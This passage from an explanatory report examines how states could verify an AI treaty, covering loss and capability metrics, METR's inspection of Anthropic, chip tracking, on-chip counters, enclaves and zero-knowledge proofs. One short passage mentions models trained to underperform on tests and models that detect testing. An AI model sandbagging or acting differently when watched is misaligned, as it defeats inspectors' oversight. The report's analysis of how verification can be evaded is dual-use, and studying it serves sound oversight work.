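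Pachocki also proposed other measurements, so these objections apply mainly to a limit on loss alone. Kaplan himself calls loss an excellent research tool. He would also track a model's overall capability once all its training is finished, its ability to evade monitoring, and how much AI speeds up AI research.

### What another state could check

OpenAI measures loss on text from its own codebase. Weights & Biases, a company that makes tools for AI developers, explains that OpenAI keeps this text out of training so that its models can't memorise it. The text is also a trade secret, so a Chinese inspector could not repeat the measurement without being shown it. Even an American inspector with access to the text could not fairly apply the measurement to a Chinese model trained on different code.

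The published figures can't be compared directly between companies either. *Anthropic Publishes Claude's Loss Curve* (Faisal, 2026) reports Kaplan's warning that only the shapes of the two companies' curves are comparable, because each company uses its own data and units. One cause, Davidmanheim explains, is that Anthropic divides text into more tokens per word, and smaller tokens are easier to predict. An inspector can correct for this by multiplying the loss per token by the number of tokens per word. For example, a loss of 0.90 per token at 1.3 tokens per word and a loss of 0.65 per token at 1.8 both come to 1.17 per word.

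Two states could agree on a common unit and on new test text that no developer had seen. They would also have to agree on its mix of languages and subjects, since a model trained mostly on Chinese predicts English less well. Inspectors would need the pretrained model from before reinforcement learning, which companies often keep private, and proof that the finished model came from it. Without that proof, the developer could give them a copy prepared for the inspection, and they would learn nothing about the model in use.

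A capability index avoids some of these difficulties, because inspectors can test the finished model. But its score depends on which benchmarks are chosen and how long the model is allowed to reason. Anthropic's version uses hundreds of benchmarks, most of them internal, according to the online reference page *Epoch AI*, so another state could not recalculate its scores. States would have to build a shared set of secret tests and replace those that models had mastered. A developer could also train a model to do badly on such tests, and some models can detect when they are being tested.

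### METR's eleven weeks at Anthropic

Someone with access to the company's data could check more of this. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) says the company can't publish everything relevant to safety because some of it, such as information on compute and training, is commercially sensitive. Anthropic gives this as its reason for letting outside evaluators work inside the company and publish their conclusions.

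METR's assessment of Anthropic, published on 5 November 2026, shows how this works when the company cooperates. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) reports that six METR employees had company equipment and office space. Their work amounted to about two and a half full-time posts, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). They held about fifteen interviews and studied data on benchmarks, training compute, staff numbers and the use of AI. METR took no payment apart from free use of Anthropic's models for the work.

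By one estimate, scores on Anthropic's capability index rose 1.9 times as fast after October 2025 as before, with a 95 per cent interval from 1.5 to 2.8. Other reasonable analyses gave results from 1.1 to 2.9. METR guessed that AI's own contribution to research accounted for about 80 per cent of the acceleration, but called this substantially uncertain.

Another possible explanation is that Anthropic may simply have benefited from large-scale reinforcement learning later than OpenAI did. *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, a forum thread begun in 2024, points out that OpenAI's models began to improve about twice as fast in 2024, when the company introduced reasoning models, and that Anthropic's made a similar jump only in late 2025. This matters for an agreement because such a jump could happen only once, whereas research done by AI could keep accelerating.

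Readers can't settle the question from METR's report, because Anthropic removed most of the key evidence. Bot Mutiny lists estimates of algorithmic progress, important intermediate measures, and details of bottlenecks and forecasts among the removed material. METR was allowed to disclose the removals and whether its findings depended on the removed evidence. But it also reports that much of this evidence had several plausible interpretations, and that researchers on both sides were very uncertain how to combine it. Publishing more of it would have helped readers judge METR's reasoning, but might not have given them a clear answer.

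Whether a company seems to have crossed a line can depend on whether one reads its public or private information. In August, Anthropic told the public that AI was speeding up its research "but not yet by a factor of 2". *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) recounts that in the private version the company gave a central estimate just below two and said the true figure could plausibly be higher. METR calculated 1.97 from one of the indicators in the private version. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees with the company that the risk of catastrophe from its July models was low, but considers it plausible that they had already crossed the company's early warning threshold. If a treaty obligation had depended on that threshold, two governments could have read the same file and disagreed about compliance.

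The inspected company also helped decide what the evaluators examined. Bot Mutiny reports that Anthropic dropped a planned check of how it divides compute between improving capabilities and safety work, before METR had reached any conclusion. METR acknowledged that criticising redactions could affect its future access to companies. Treaty inspectors would need rights that the inspected side could not withdraw during an inspection, and a government would have to grant those rights to people working for its main rival.

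## Which chip designs would help inspectors, and which would hinder them?

The most useful chips for an inspector would reliably report where they are and how much they have computed. Location checks are nearly ready for use, and the US Congress is considering a law that could require them for exported chips. Features that could check a compute threshold are years away, and most chips already in data centres would lack them. Chips are also getting harder to count, because China is building its own supply and newer designs don't fit the units that agreements use.

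### How ready the helpful designs are

*Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* rates twenty mechanisms by readiness. "Near-term" means a mechanism needs engineering work but no basic research, "requires R&D" means it is plausible but has no working prototype, and "speculative" means it is only an idea. The table applies these ratings to the designs that matter most for an agreement. Inference-only chips have no rating.

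| Design | What it would help verify | Readiness | What it must withstand |
|---|---|---|---|
| Location check by signal delay | That declared chips are still in the right region | Near-term | Theft of the chip's secret key |
| Counter for operations | Total training compute | Requires R&D | Altered firmware |
| Guarantee processor beside the chip | Compute used, training data, links to other chips | Requires R&D | Someone opening the enclosure |
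| Off-switch controlled by a licence | That only approved work runs | Requires R&D | Reused licences, deliberate electrical faults |
| Limit on links between chips | That a small cluster is not part of a large training run | Speculative inside the chip, near-term outside it | Compressed traffic, hidden connections |
| Inference-only chip | A ban on training | Not rated | Owners who adapt it for training |

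### Location checks

A chip's owner can delay its signed reply to a server but can't speed it up, so the chip can appear farther away than it is but not closer. This suits export controls, because a chip sold to a company in Malaysia has to answer a Malaysian server quickly, which it can't do from Beijing. GPS would be a poor substitute, according to Transformer's *Chip location verification is the new export control battleground*, because its signals don't get through data centre walls and are easy to fake. *Location Verification for AI Chips*, from the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, says that timing replies is much less precise than GPS but precise enough for enforcing export controls.

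A treaty needs more precision. Each extra millisecond in the round trip adds 150 kilometres to the possible distance, and part of the delay comes from network equipment and the chip itself. A state that moved declared chips to a secret site in the same province might still pass the check. Inspectors could put their own server inside the declared data centre, but if they can get in to install a server, they can also count the chips. Remote checks are therefore most useful for deciding which sites to visit. A chip that stops responding may be broken, switched off or hidden, and only a visit can establish which.

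*Tracking AI Chips*, a September 2026 report from Georgetown University's CSET, reaches a similar conclusion about smuggling. Its authors consider timed signals, backed by physical inspections, more robust than inventory software or video inspections. They expect such a system to produce leads and raise smugglers' costs, but warn that its shortcomings have received too little attention. They would also make one body responsible for knowing where each chip should be, even after several resales.

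The servers would cost little compared with the chips. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* gives one estimate of less than $1 million over several years for several dozen servers. Transformer reports a higher estimate from IAPS of $2.5 million to $12.5 million a year, based on 100 to 500 servers at about $25,000 each per year. For comparison, $12.5 million would buy only about 400 H100s.

### Location checks in products and in law

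Much of the technology is already in the chips. James Petrie of the Future of Life Institute told Transformer that, according to Nvidia's documentation, its processors contain the key that location checks need. Researchers have demonstrated these checks on H100s using ordinary cloud servers. IAPS estimates that a wider rollout could take as little as six months.

In December 2025 Nvidia announced Fleet Intelligence, a tool that lets customers monitor their chips across data centres. Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia details new software that enables location tracking for AI GPUs* reports that it can track the chips' location, power use and temperature. Because customers choose whether to install it, the tool does little against smugglers or cheating states, though it can help an honest company find its own hardware. Newsroom America's *Media Monitor* (2026) reports that Nvidia would not say whether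 the technology could prevent smuggling.

The Chip Security Act, a bill introduced in Congress in May 2025, would require some form of check. Its first version gave the government 180 days to act, but the version a House committee passed in March 2026 allows a year (Rehman, 2026). The Commerce Department could choose between several mechanisms, including timed signals, on-site audits and written assurances from companies. In *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act*, Rehman, a blogger with no legal background, objects that the bill calls only for "periodic" audits. Nuclear inspectors use surprise visits because a site's owner can clear it before a scheduled one.

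The industry has given mixed signals about whether the checks would work. In March 2026 the Semiconductor Industry Association, to which Nvidia belongs, called the tracking rules "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". In November Bill Foster, a Democratic congressman who co-sponsored the bill, said that Nvidia's representatives had told him privately that they could track the chips. His account, reported in Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026), rests on conversations because Nvidia put nothing in writing.

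Supporters have tried to add the bill to the annual defence bill, which Congress nearly always passes. Political Wire's *Tim Scott Endorses Chip Measures for Defense Bill* (2026) reports that the chair of the Senate Banking Committee backed a group of chip measures on 3 December. Five days later, a senior House Republican released the defence bill's text, which includes new chip-tracking requirements for businesses. *US House set to consider defense bill with new China chip restrictions* (Shepardson and Freifeld, 2026) reports that the House could vote on it within days.

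The Chip Security Act's rules cover American chips abroad but not those in American data centres. That makes sense for export controls, but a treaty with China would have to cover chips in both countries.

### Counting and licensing on the chip

A location check cannot show what a chip is computing. The H100 already has counters for floating-point operations, memory access and power use, and a regulator could adapt them cheaply. But Nvidia built them to find faults, and anyone who controls the firmware can access them. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* therefore describes them as suitable for domestic rules and cooperative companies, but weak against an adversary.

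Petrie has proposed spreading thousands of small security blocks across each chip. Each block controls a circuit that the chip needs and holds an allowance that falls as the chip works. When the allowance runs out, the block stops that circuit until a regulator signs a new licence. At 40,000 transistors per block, 10,000 blocks would take up 0.5 per cent of the H100's 80 billion transistors. However, *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* doubts that so few transistors per block leave room for protection against attackers who measure the block's power use or disturb its voltage.

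Another design, the flexible hardware-enabled guarantee (FlexHEG), puts the AI chip and a separate guarantee processor in one sealed enclosure. Everything that enters or leaves the chip passes through the processor, which can count operations, record which data the chip used for training and control which other chips it works with. If someone opens the enclosure, the device erases its secret keys and can permanently disable the chip. Nobody has published how much this design would slow a chip down.

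FlexHEG's designers admit that early versions may have to compromise on security and that strong physical protection could take several years. But Scher and Thiergart think engineers could design and test one version in less than two years and then add it to existing chips. Baker and colleagues agree that add-on devices could make older hardware easier to verify, but expect the strongest versions to need redesigned equipment around the chip. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* cites an estimate that counters built into the chip would take 18 months to four years to develop, and that it would take another four years until enough chips have them.

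The necessary protection depends on the attacker. A company that wants to avoid reporting would mostly look for software weaknesses, which signed firmware can largely prevent. A state has laboratories that can open a chip and alter its circuits, but doing this to thousands of chips would be impractical. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* therefore recommends chips that show evidence of tampering, as seals and cameras at nuclear sites do, so that inspectors can find it later. That standard seems achievable, but it gives no protection against a factory that puts the same hidden flaw into every chip, which is a serious worry if the state under inspection owns the factory.

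### Limits on links between chips

Scher and Thiergart suggest limiting the links between chips, because chips that run a chatbot exchange far less data than chips in a large training run. Their example is a group of 128 chips with fast links inside the group and a very slow connection to the outside, enough for text but not for training. Inspectors would need access to the cables but not to the operator's code.

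Conventional training has to send far more data than text generation does. If 128 H100s ran Microsoft's MAI-Thinking-1 at a tenth of their top speed, they would generate about 180,000 tokens, or less than a megabyte of text, per second. One full set of training adjustments to the model's trillion parameters, at 16 bits each, is two terabytes and would take several weeks to send at that rate.

Low-communication training needs so little bandwidth that a limit meant to prevent it would have to be close to what text services need, which leaves little room for services that handle images or video. A higher limit would not stop such training. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* describes a proposal to cap traffic outside an approved group of chips at 1 gigabyte a second, but Google DeepMind's simulated training across distant sites needed at most 5 gigabits a second, or about 0.6 gigabytes.

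### Chips that can only run models

A chip that could run a model but not train one would make it much easier to tell the two activities apart. Inspectors could check the type of chip once instead of monitoring its use every day.

It is hard to design a chip that can run AI models but not train them, because training and inference use much the same arithmetic. Training also requires the chip to keep its intermediate results, work backwards through the model and change the parameters. A designer can slow these steps by leaving out memory, fast links or longer number formats. Companies such as Groq already make processors specialised for inference, but they design them for speed, not to prevent owners from training models. An agreement would need a restriction in the circuits that a software update could not remove.

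Even chips that could only run inference would contribute to some kinds of training, because they could generate the attempts a model learns from in reinforcement learning or the training text for a smaller model. Designers could prevent their use in reinforcement learning by permanently fixing a model's parameters in the silicon, so that the parameters could not be updated. But the chip would become useless once customers wanted a newer model, so buyers might accept it only if a treaty kept models the same for years.

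### Chips that are harder to control

All these features depend on someone being able to tell chipmakers what to build, which is realistic for now. TSMC, Samsung and Intel dominate advanced production, and as of 2023 fewer than two dozen factories could make chips of the 14-nanometre generation or better, according to *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*.

China is trying to end its dependence on those companies. Huawei and Cambricon already sell Chinese AI chips, and Transformer reported in 2025 that China aimed to triple its AI chip production within a year, although its chips were still far behind American ones in quality and scale. Experts disagree about how long this gap will last. Assessments collected in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* range from "generations behind" in key equipment to near parity with recent Western designs.

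The number of Chinese chips matters as much to a verifier as their quality, because many slower chips can do the same training as fewer fast ones. If China can make chips in large numbers, America can no longer impose a chip feature by itself, and monitors will have to count chips at Chinese factories with China's consent. Tighter export controls could make this happen sooner. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* cites a game-theoretic model in which overly strict controls speed up the rival's innovation. The American defence bill carries that risk. Shepardson and Freifeld report that it would ban exports of Nvidia's Blackwell chips to China for 18 months and push allies to sell China less chipmaking equipment.

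Custom chips from American companies are a smaller problem. Google and Amazon design their own AI processors, so each verification feature has to work on several designs. But TSMC makes these chips too, so monitors could count them at its factories.

Counting chips is misleading for some products already on sale. Cerebras sells a processor made from an entire silicon wafer, the disc that other companies cut into many chips. Its WSE-3 has four trillion transistors, fifty times as many as an H100. A register that listed it as one chip would badly underestimate it, and a limit on links between chips would not affect the connections inside the wafer. Inspectors could solve both problems simply by measuring computing speed and memory.

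Consumer graphics cards are individually weak, but people own millions of them. Nvidia's RTX 5090 has 32 gigabytes of memory. Conventional training takes about 16 bytes per parameter, so one card has enough memory to train a model of roughly two billion parameters, compared with five billion on an H100. The cards also lack the fast links that connect data-centre chips. They are impractical for training a frontier model today, but low-communication training and larger memories would make them more useful, and nobody keeps a register of who owns them.

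Some experimental processors would hinder inspectors more. Photonic chips calculate with light, and analogue chips represent numbers as voltages or currents. Neuromorphic chips imitate the pulses that nerve cells send; Intel supplies one, Loihi 2, to researchers. A few companies sell small versions of these chips for narrow tasks, but developers still train large models on digital electronics. Electrical noise and limited precision make analogue hardware better suited to inference than to training.

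If one of these technologies worked for training, inspectors would lose several clues. The chips might use far less electricity and give off less heat. Many could come from older production lines, which exist in more countries than the factories for leading AI chips. A neuromorphic chip does not perform floating-point operations in the usual sense, so a threshold in FLOP would have no clear meaning for it. An agreement could instead require measuring how fast a new type of processor completes a standard training task and converting the result into H100-equivalents.

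### One chip, several speeds

Even an ordinary digital chip's computing power is hard to express in H100-equivalents, because its speed depends on the number format. An 8-bit number can take only 256 values, compared with 65,536 for a 16-bit number, but it needs smaller circuits and less data traffic. An H100 therefore performs about 2 × 10^15 operations a second in 8-bit arithmetic and half as many in 16-bit.

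This explains an apparent contradiction. MIRI calculates that sixteen H100s would take 730 days to perform 10^24 FLOP, whereas the calculation at the start of this subject gave about five years. Both are correct on their own assumptions:

| Number format | Share of top speed | Time for 10^24 FLOP on 16 H100s |
|---|---|---|
| 16-bit | 100% | 730 days |
| 16-bit | 40% | 5 years |
| 8-bit | 100% | 365 days |
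| 8-bit | 50% | 730 days |
| 8-bit | 40% | 2.5 years |

No real training run keeps its chips at full speed, so MIRI's figure makes most sense as 8-bit arithmetic at half speed. An inspector who assumed 16-bit arithmetic at 40 per cent of full speed would underestimate such a site's computing power by a factor of 2.5.

Newer chips add shorter number formats. By Nvidia's specifications, a B200 is about 2.3 times as fast as an H100 in both 16-bit and 8-bit arithmetic. It can also work with 4-bit numbers, at about 9 × 10^15 operations a second, which is 4.5 times the H100's fastest speed. The H100 has no circuits for 4-bit arithmetic. MIRI's limit of 16 H100-equivalents would therefore allow seven B200s if the chips are compared in 16-bit or 8-bit arithmetic, or three if each is rated at its fastest speed. Advertised speeds can be twice as high as these, because makers sometimes assume that the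 chip can skip half of the numbers.

American export controls deal with this by multiplying a chip's speed by the number of bits:

score = operations per second × bits per number

An H100 scores about 1.6 × 10^16 in either format, and a B200 scores 3.6 × 10^16 in all three, so a B200 counts as 2.3 H100s whichever format is used. This is a sensible way to count hardware, but it works less well for the total compute of a training run. DeepSeek trained its V3 model largely in 8-bit arithmetic with little loss of quality, yet a total weighted by bits would count each 8-bit operation as half a 16-bit one. A treaty could use the weighted score for limits on hardware and a plain count of operations for limits on training. Inspectors who estimate what a site could have trained would then have to assume the shortest format in which training works.

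### What happens to the chips already in use

A new design rule affects only new chips. If the world's total computing power grows by a factor g each year and nobody retires old chips, the share that predates the rule after t years is:

share = 1 / g^t

Epoch AI puts growth in chip sales at 2.5-fold a year. If sales keep growing at that rate, the total in use will too. The table also includes a slower rate, in case investment in AI falls.

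| Yearly growth in computing power | After 1 year | After 2 years | After 3 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5-fold | 67% | 44% | 30% |
| 2.5-fold | 40% | 16% | 6% |

At the faster rate, today's chips, which lack the new feature, would be only 6 per cent of the total after three years. This would help an agreement meant to keep a secret project far behind the leaders. It would help much less against a project with a fixed goal, because the old chips could do as much training as before. Today's stock is about 20 million H100-equivalents, almost 700 times what a 100-day run of 10^26 FLOP needs.

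The longer a secure counter takes to develop, the more chips will be made without one. If development takes 18 months, the stock of chips without a counter will grow from 20 million to about 80 million H100-equivalents before the first new chip leaves the factory. If it takes four years, the stock will reach nearly 800 million, assuming growth can continue at that rate for so long. A simple feature that is ready now may therefore be more useful than a much better one in 2030.

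States would have to rely on monitoring tools that can be added to old chips after manufacture. Some chips, including the H100, could get location checks through a firmware update, and others could at least get network taps and power sensors. Chips that cannot take any of these would have to go into a few monitored buildings, where inspectors can count them. Scher and Thiergart list gathering and tracking existing chips among the early tasks. States would also have to track each chip in a register until it is destroyed, because companies that switch to more efficient chips will sell their old ones cheaply, and a secret project could buy them.

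### Who would accept such chips?

Political objections to these designs may be harder to overcome than technical ones. In the summer of 2025, China's internet regulator summoned Nvidia over its H20 chip. According to *China Accuses Nvidia of Putting Backdoors into Their Chips* (Schneier, 2025), the regulator said American experts had revealed that Nvidia's chips could report their location and be shut down remotely. Nvidia replied that its chips contain no kill switches or back doors. Transformer points out that a location check based on signal delay needs neither.

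China's suspicion of location checks is understandable. Reuters' *US lawmaker targets Nvidia chip smuggling* describes an early plan by Foster, the US lawmaker, that would also have stopped unlicensed chips from starting up. When lawmakers moved to add three chip measures to the defence bill in July 2026, Beijing denounced the measures as a threat to global supply chains (Chow, 2026, *Beijing denounces US chip curbs as threat to global supply chains*). If China first encounters location checks as a US measure aimed against it, it may be less willing to accept them in a treaty.

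Privacy advocates compare the Chip Security Act with the Clipper Chip, a 1990s encryption device with a built-in way for the American government to read messages. The Center for AI Safety Action Fund, which campaigns for the bill, replies that a location check doesn't decrypt anything. Companies would keep the data and inform the authorities only if they had credible evidence of diversion or tampering. That is a good answer for an American customer, but a foreign government would still see an American company with a duty to report to Washington. Usage logs are more sensitive than location because they can reveal what a laboratory is working on. For these logs, *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* describes an unavoidable conflict between perfect privacy and perfect verification.

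Tech Policy Press' *Why Tracking the Location of AI Chips Is a Mirage* points out that a chip's location doesn't reveal who is using it or for what. A chip in Singapore may be serving an American company or training a model for an intermediary with ties to China. A treaty would therefore need usage records as well. The article also says that tracking at scale would take reliable international cooperation that does not exist. A treaty would have to create the cooperation that export controls currently do without.

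Off-switches raise the strongest sovereignty objections. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* notes that the International Atomic Energy Agency cannot turn off a country's reactors from abroad, and few states would give a rival that power over their data centres. One reply is to require several governments to approve any shutdown, but nobody has worked out a detailed design. Another is to build chips that only report. Baker and colleagues advise caution with any device that both reports and enforces. Reporting alone would be enough for verification and would give other states less to fear.

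Chipmakers worry that foreign customers will switch to Huawei if American chips report on their owners. In 2025 Huawei was too far behind for most customers to switch, but that may not last. A treaty that required the same features in Chinese chips would remove this disadvantage for American chipmakers. But American inspectors would then have to trust reports from chips that Chinese companies designed and made, and Chinese inspectors would have the same problem with Nvidia's chips.

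Baker and colleagues would avoid some of this distrust by using separate devices that both sides have examined. To check features inside the chip, each side could pick chips at random from the other's production and take them apart. If 1 per cent of the chips had hidden changes, a random sample of 300 would have a 95 per cent chance of including at least one of them, and would cost about $9 million at the price of an H100. But the inspectors would also have to recognise the change, and Baker and colleagues list checking a scanned chip against its published design as an unsolved problem.

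## Can a computation be proved to comply without being revealed?

A developer can prove some facts about a secret model without showing it to anyone. But purely mathematical proofs are far too slow to cover a whole training run, and the methods that could work for leading models rely on hardware or buildings that both sides would have to trust. In 2026, researchers using AI found weaknesses in some of the cryptography used for secure communication, which verification equipment would also need.

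An inspector could check whether a developer complied with a training limit by reading its code, data and model. Governments are unlikely to let a rival do this, because the rival could steal the model, and a stolen copy works as well as the original. The inspector therefore needs a way to find out whether, for example, a training run stayed below 10^24 FLOP without learning anything else.

Most solutions start with a commitment. The developer calculates a hash, a short string of digits that depends on every bit of a file but doesn't reveal its contents, and gives it to the inspector. Any later change to the file would change the hash, so the developer can no longer swap one model for another undetected. To commit to a million files, the developer hashes each one and then keeps hashing the results in pairs until one hash remains. This structure is called a Merkle tree. The developer can later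 prove that a file belonged to the original set by showing it together with 20 other hashes from the tree.

### Repeating part of the training

The most direct check is to repeat some of the training and compare the results. Su, Yao and colleagues (2026), in *OVIG*, describe a version for customers who pay another company to train a model:

1. The customer publishes the starting model, the data, the training rules and the random seeds, which together fix every step in advance.
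2. The company trains the model, saves its state at regular intervals and commits to all the saved states.
3. A random draw then selects some of the intervals.
4. A committee repeats the training in those intervals and compares its results with the saved ones.

If a fraction f of the intervals is false and the committee checks q of them, it will pick at least one false interval with a probability of about:

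1 − (1 − f)^q

If the company falsified 5 per cent of the intervals, 60 checks would have a 95 per cent chance of including at least one false interval. If it falsified only one interval in a thousand, that chance would fall to 6 per cent.

Honest repetitions of a computation don't give identical results, because computers round numbers and the order of additions affects the rounding. Suppose a chip keeps three significant digits and has to add 1,000, 4 and 4. If it starts with 1,000 + 4, it rounds 1,004 down to 1,000, and adding the second 4 gives 1,000 again. If it starts with 4 + 4, the total is 1,008, which it rounds up to 1,010. Different chips split long sums in different ways, and over thousands of training steps the small differences build up, so the committee has to distinguish them from cheating.

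One solution is to force every chip to round in the same way, which slows training. Su and colleagues instead measured how much results differ between chips when nobody cheats. They ran the same training on ten kinds of chip, nine from Nvidia and one from AMD, and set the tolerance at three times the differences they found. They compared the adjustments computed from the training data rather than the finished parameters, where later processing can hide a deviation. The method caught every cheat they tried, including one designed to stay within the tolerance, but they don't expect it to detect every departure from the rules.

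False alarms were rare, affecting at most 1.1 per cent of honest intervals even when the researchers reused a tolerance measured on different data. Two rival states would still need a procedure for handling them, because if 0.5 per cent of honest intervals failed, checking 60 intervals from an honest developer would produce at least one false alarm about a quarter of the time.

The checks added a computational overhead of 14.3 per cent. Forcing identical results added about 68 per cent, or 4.75 times as much. The tests covered only the further training of existing models, the largest of which had 4 billion parameters.

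For a larger model, storage becomes a problem. At 12 bytes per parameter, a common size for a saved training state, each saved state of DeepSeek-V3 would take up 8 terabytes. The table shows the effect of saving at different intervals over the model's 235,000 training steps.

| Steps between saved states | Storage | Share of training repeated in 60 checks |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.9 million terabytes | 0.03% |
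| 100 | 19,000 terabytes | 2.6% |
| 2,000 | 950 terabytes | 51% |

An interval of around 100 steps looks like a reasonable compromise, and the storage would be a small expense for a company that can afford such a run.

Privacy is a bigger obstacle for a treaty. Su and colleagues assume that the starting model and the data are public, and their method doesn't protect the data in a dispute. They also rely on the company losing a deposit if it cheats, which would hardly deter a state seeking a military advantage. Governments could use the same checks only if the repetition took place somewhere that kept the model and data secret.

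### Attestation from secure enclaves

A secure enclave is a protected part of a processor, designed so that even the machine's owner cannot read or change its contents. An inspector could use one to test a rival's model for dangerous skills. The two sides first agree on a test program and calculate its hash. The developer's chip loads the program into the enclave, calculates the hash again, and signs it with a secret key that the chipmaker has certified. This signed statement is called an attestation, and several on-chip mechanisms proposed for treaties depend on it. After both sides check the attestation, the developer sends the encrypted model into the enclave, the inspector sends the encrypted questions, and the enclave releases only the agreed result.

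Scher and Thiergart suggest using an enclave to evaluate models. The enclave could also show that the tested model has the same code and weights as the one in public use, which would stop a developer from preparing a weaker copy for the inspection.

Enclaves slow computation only slightly. *Confidential Computing on NVIDIA H100 GPU* (Zhu, Yin and colleagues, 2024) reports a slowdown of less than 7 per cent for most typical questions to a language model, and close to zero for the largest model tested, which had 70 billion parameters. Nvidia says that its newer Blackwell chips run at nearly full speed with the protection on. These figures are for running models, whereas training across thousands of chips also requires encrypting the traffic between them.

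The inspector has to trust the company that made the chip and certified its key. Su and colleagues point out that the guarantee also depends on the enclave not leaking information through side effects, such as how long an operation takes.

### Zero-knowledge proofs

A zero-knowledge proof convinces someone that a statement is true without giving them any other information. The inspector doesn't have to trust the developer's hardware.

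Checking can be much cheaper than computing. Most of a language model's work consists of multiplying matrices, which are large tables of numbers. Suppose a developer says that A × B = C, where each matrix has n rows and n columns. Repeating the multiplication in the standard way takes n³ small multiplications. An inspector can instead pick a random column of numbers, r, and test whether:

A × (B × r) = C × r

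This takes 3n² multiplications, about 3,300 times fewer than multiplying the matrices directly when n is 10,000. If C contains an error and the inspector draws r from a large enough range, the two sides will almost certainly differ. Zero-knowledge systems use related random tests and hide the matrices behind commitments.

*zkLLMPoT* (Liang, Guo and colleagues, 2026) applies this kind of proof to language models. The inspector chooses a measure, such as how well the model predicts text, and the developer commits to the model. The inspector chooses the test text only after this commitment, so the developer cannot tune the model to it. The developer then returns the score with a proof that the committed model achieved it. The inspector learns the model's general design but not its weights.

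Liang and colleagues estimate that, for a model with 13 billion parameters and a text of 512 tokens, the proof takes 131 seconds on one Nvidia A100, an older data-centre chip. Running the model on that text would take about a tenth of a second, so the proof takes roughly 1,200 times as long. Checking it takes less than half a second. The researchers added up these times from measurements of separate parts and have not timed a complete proof. Encouragingly, a model 104 times larger took only 8.3 times as long. The developer must also make a cryptographic commitment once for each model, which would take about a day on one A100 for DeepSeek-V3.

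Such a proof would suit a limit on pretraining loss like the one Pachocki proposed. A Chinese inspector could choose new text, and OpenAI could prove its model's loss on that text without handing the model over. But Liang and colleagues designed the method mainly to catch companies that exaggerate their models' performance. A company under a capability limit would want to look weak, so it could commit to a deliberately damaged model and truthfully prove that the model predicts badly.

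To prevent this, inspectors could demand proofs that the model in public use is the committed one. Such proofs are also slow. *Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* (2026) reports that zkLLM, an earlier system, needs 388 seconds to prove one use of a model with 7 billion parameters. The paper offers a much faster method, in which the developer commits to every intermediate result in 5.8 milliseconds and then reveals a random sample. But the sample includes some of the model's weights, so each check reveals a little of what the developer wants to protect.

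Proving how a developer trained a model is much harder, because the proof has to cover every training step. Liang and colleagues cite Kaizen, a 2024 system that takes 882 seconds to prove each step for an image model with 10 million parameters. At that rate, proving a run with as many steps as DeepSeek-V3's would take more than six years, even for a model that small. Developers therefore can't yet use zero-knowledge proofs to show that a large model's training stayed below a compute threshold.

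### A data centre that both sides trust

Two states could also build a data centre together and re-run samples of each other's declared work there. The operator of an ordinary data centre would commit to its records, and inspectors would choose which to check. The operator would bring the encrypted model and data to the shared site. Software that both sides had examined would repeat the work there and output only whether the results matched. Guards from both countries would watch the building, and any equipment that stored data would be destroyed before it left.

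The centre would use ordinary chips at ordinary speed, so in principle it could check models of any size. Re-running 1 per cent of the work of a site with 100,000 H100s would take about 1,000 H100s, which would cost about $31 million at 2025 prices and draw 1.4 megawatts. This is a modest expense compared with the site itself, but rival states have never shared such a centre, so nobody knows what the security would cost. Baker and colleagues still list building small clusters that both sides can physically secure as an open task.

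Re-running a program shows that it produces the declared result, but the program may not be what the operator says it is. An operator could try to hide forbidden training inside work that looks permitted. Detecting code and data designed for this purpose is one of the unsolved problems that Baker and colleagues list.

| Method | Extra cost | Largest model so far | Trend in cost | What the inspector can't tell |
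|---|---|---|---|---|
| Repeating saved training steps | 14% more computation, plus storage | 4 billion parameters, further training only | Falling, from about 68% for an earlier method | Whether the developer recorded every run |
| Enclave attestation | Less than 7% for most questions | 70 billion parameters, running only | Falling with newer chips | Whether someone has stolen the chip's key |
| Zero-knowledge proof | About 1,200 times the computation | 13 billion parameters, one evaluation | Falling from a very high level | How the developer trained the model |
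| Trusted data centre | 1% more chips to check 1% of the work | None shared by rival states | No data yet | Whether the declared program hides another |

None of these methods can rule out undeclared chips. A state could prove everything about its declared training runs and carry out another one on chips it had not declared. Inspectors still depend on chip tracking, intelligence and informants to find those chips.

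### Do the foundations hold?

In October 2025, researchers from Georgia Tech, Purdue University and the company Synkhronix published *TEE.fail*, an attack on the enclaves in current Intel and AMD server processors. With physical access to a machine and less than $1,000 of equipment, they obtained the keys that sign attestations. They could produce valid attestations for software that was not running in an enclave, and they showed that this also undermined attestations for Nvidia's AI chips. Two other studies that autumn, *Battering RAM* and *WireTap*, broke enclaves in servers with an older type of memory.

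Intel and AMD do not claim that their enclaves protect against physical attacks. This exclusion is reasonable for a bank that rents computers from a large cloud company. But under a treaty, the suspected state owns the building and can open any machine in it, so an attestation from today's hardware is worth little unless inspectors also control access to the machine. Better hardware may resist these attacks, but it will also have to resist new ones for as long as the treaty lasts.

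The mathematics can fail too. HAWK was a candidate for an American standard for digital signatures that quantum computers could not forge, and it had survived two years of expert review. In July 2026, Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) announced an attack that significantly weakened it. PostQuantum.com's *RSA-896 Factored With Claude, 16 Days After RSA-260* (2026) reports that HAWK's designers withdrew it the next day. One researcher and an AI model found the attack in 60 hours for about $100,000. It effectively halved the key's strength, which is measured in bits. Each bit doubles the attacker's work, so halving a strength of 128 bits would cut the work from 2^128 operations to 2^64.

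HAWK was not yet in use, so nobody had to replace any equipment. If treaty negotiators had chosen it in 2025 and had it hardwired into a million chips, the signed reports from all those chips would have become doubtful at once.

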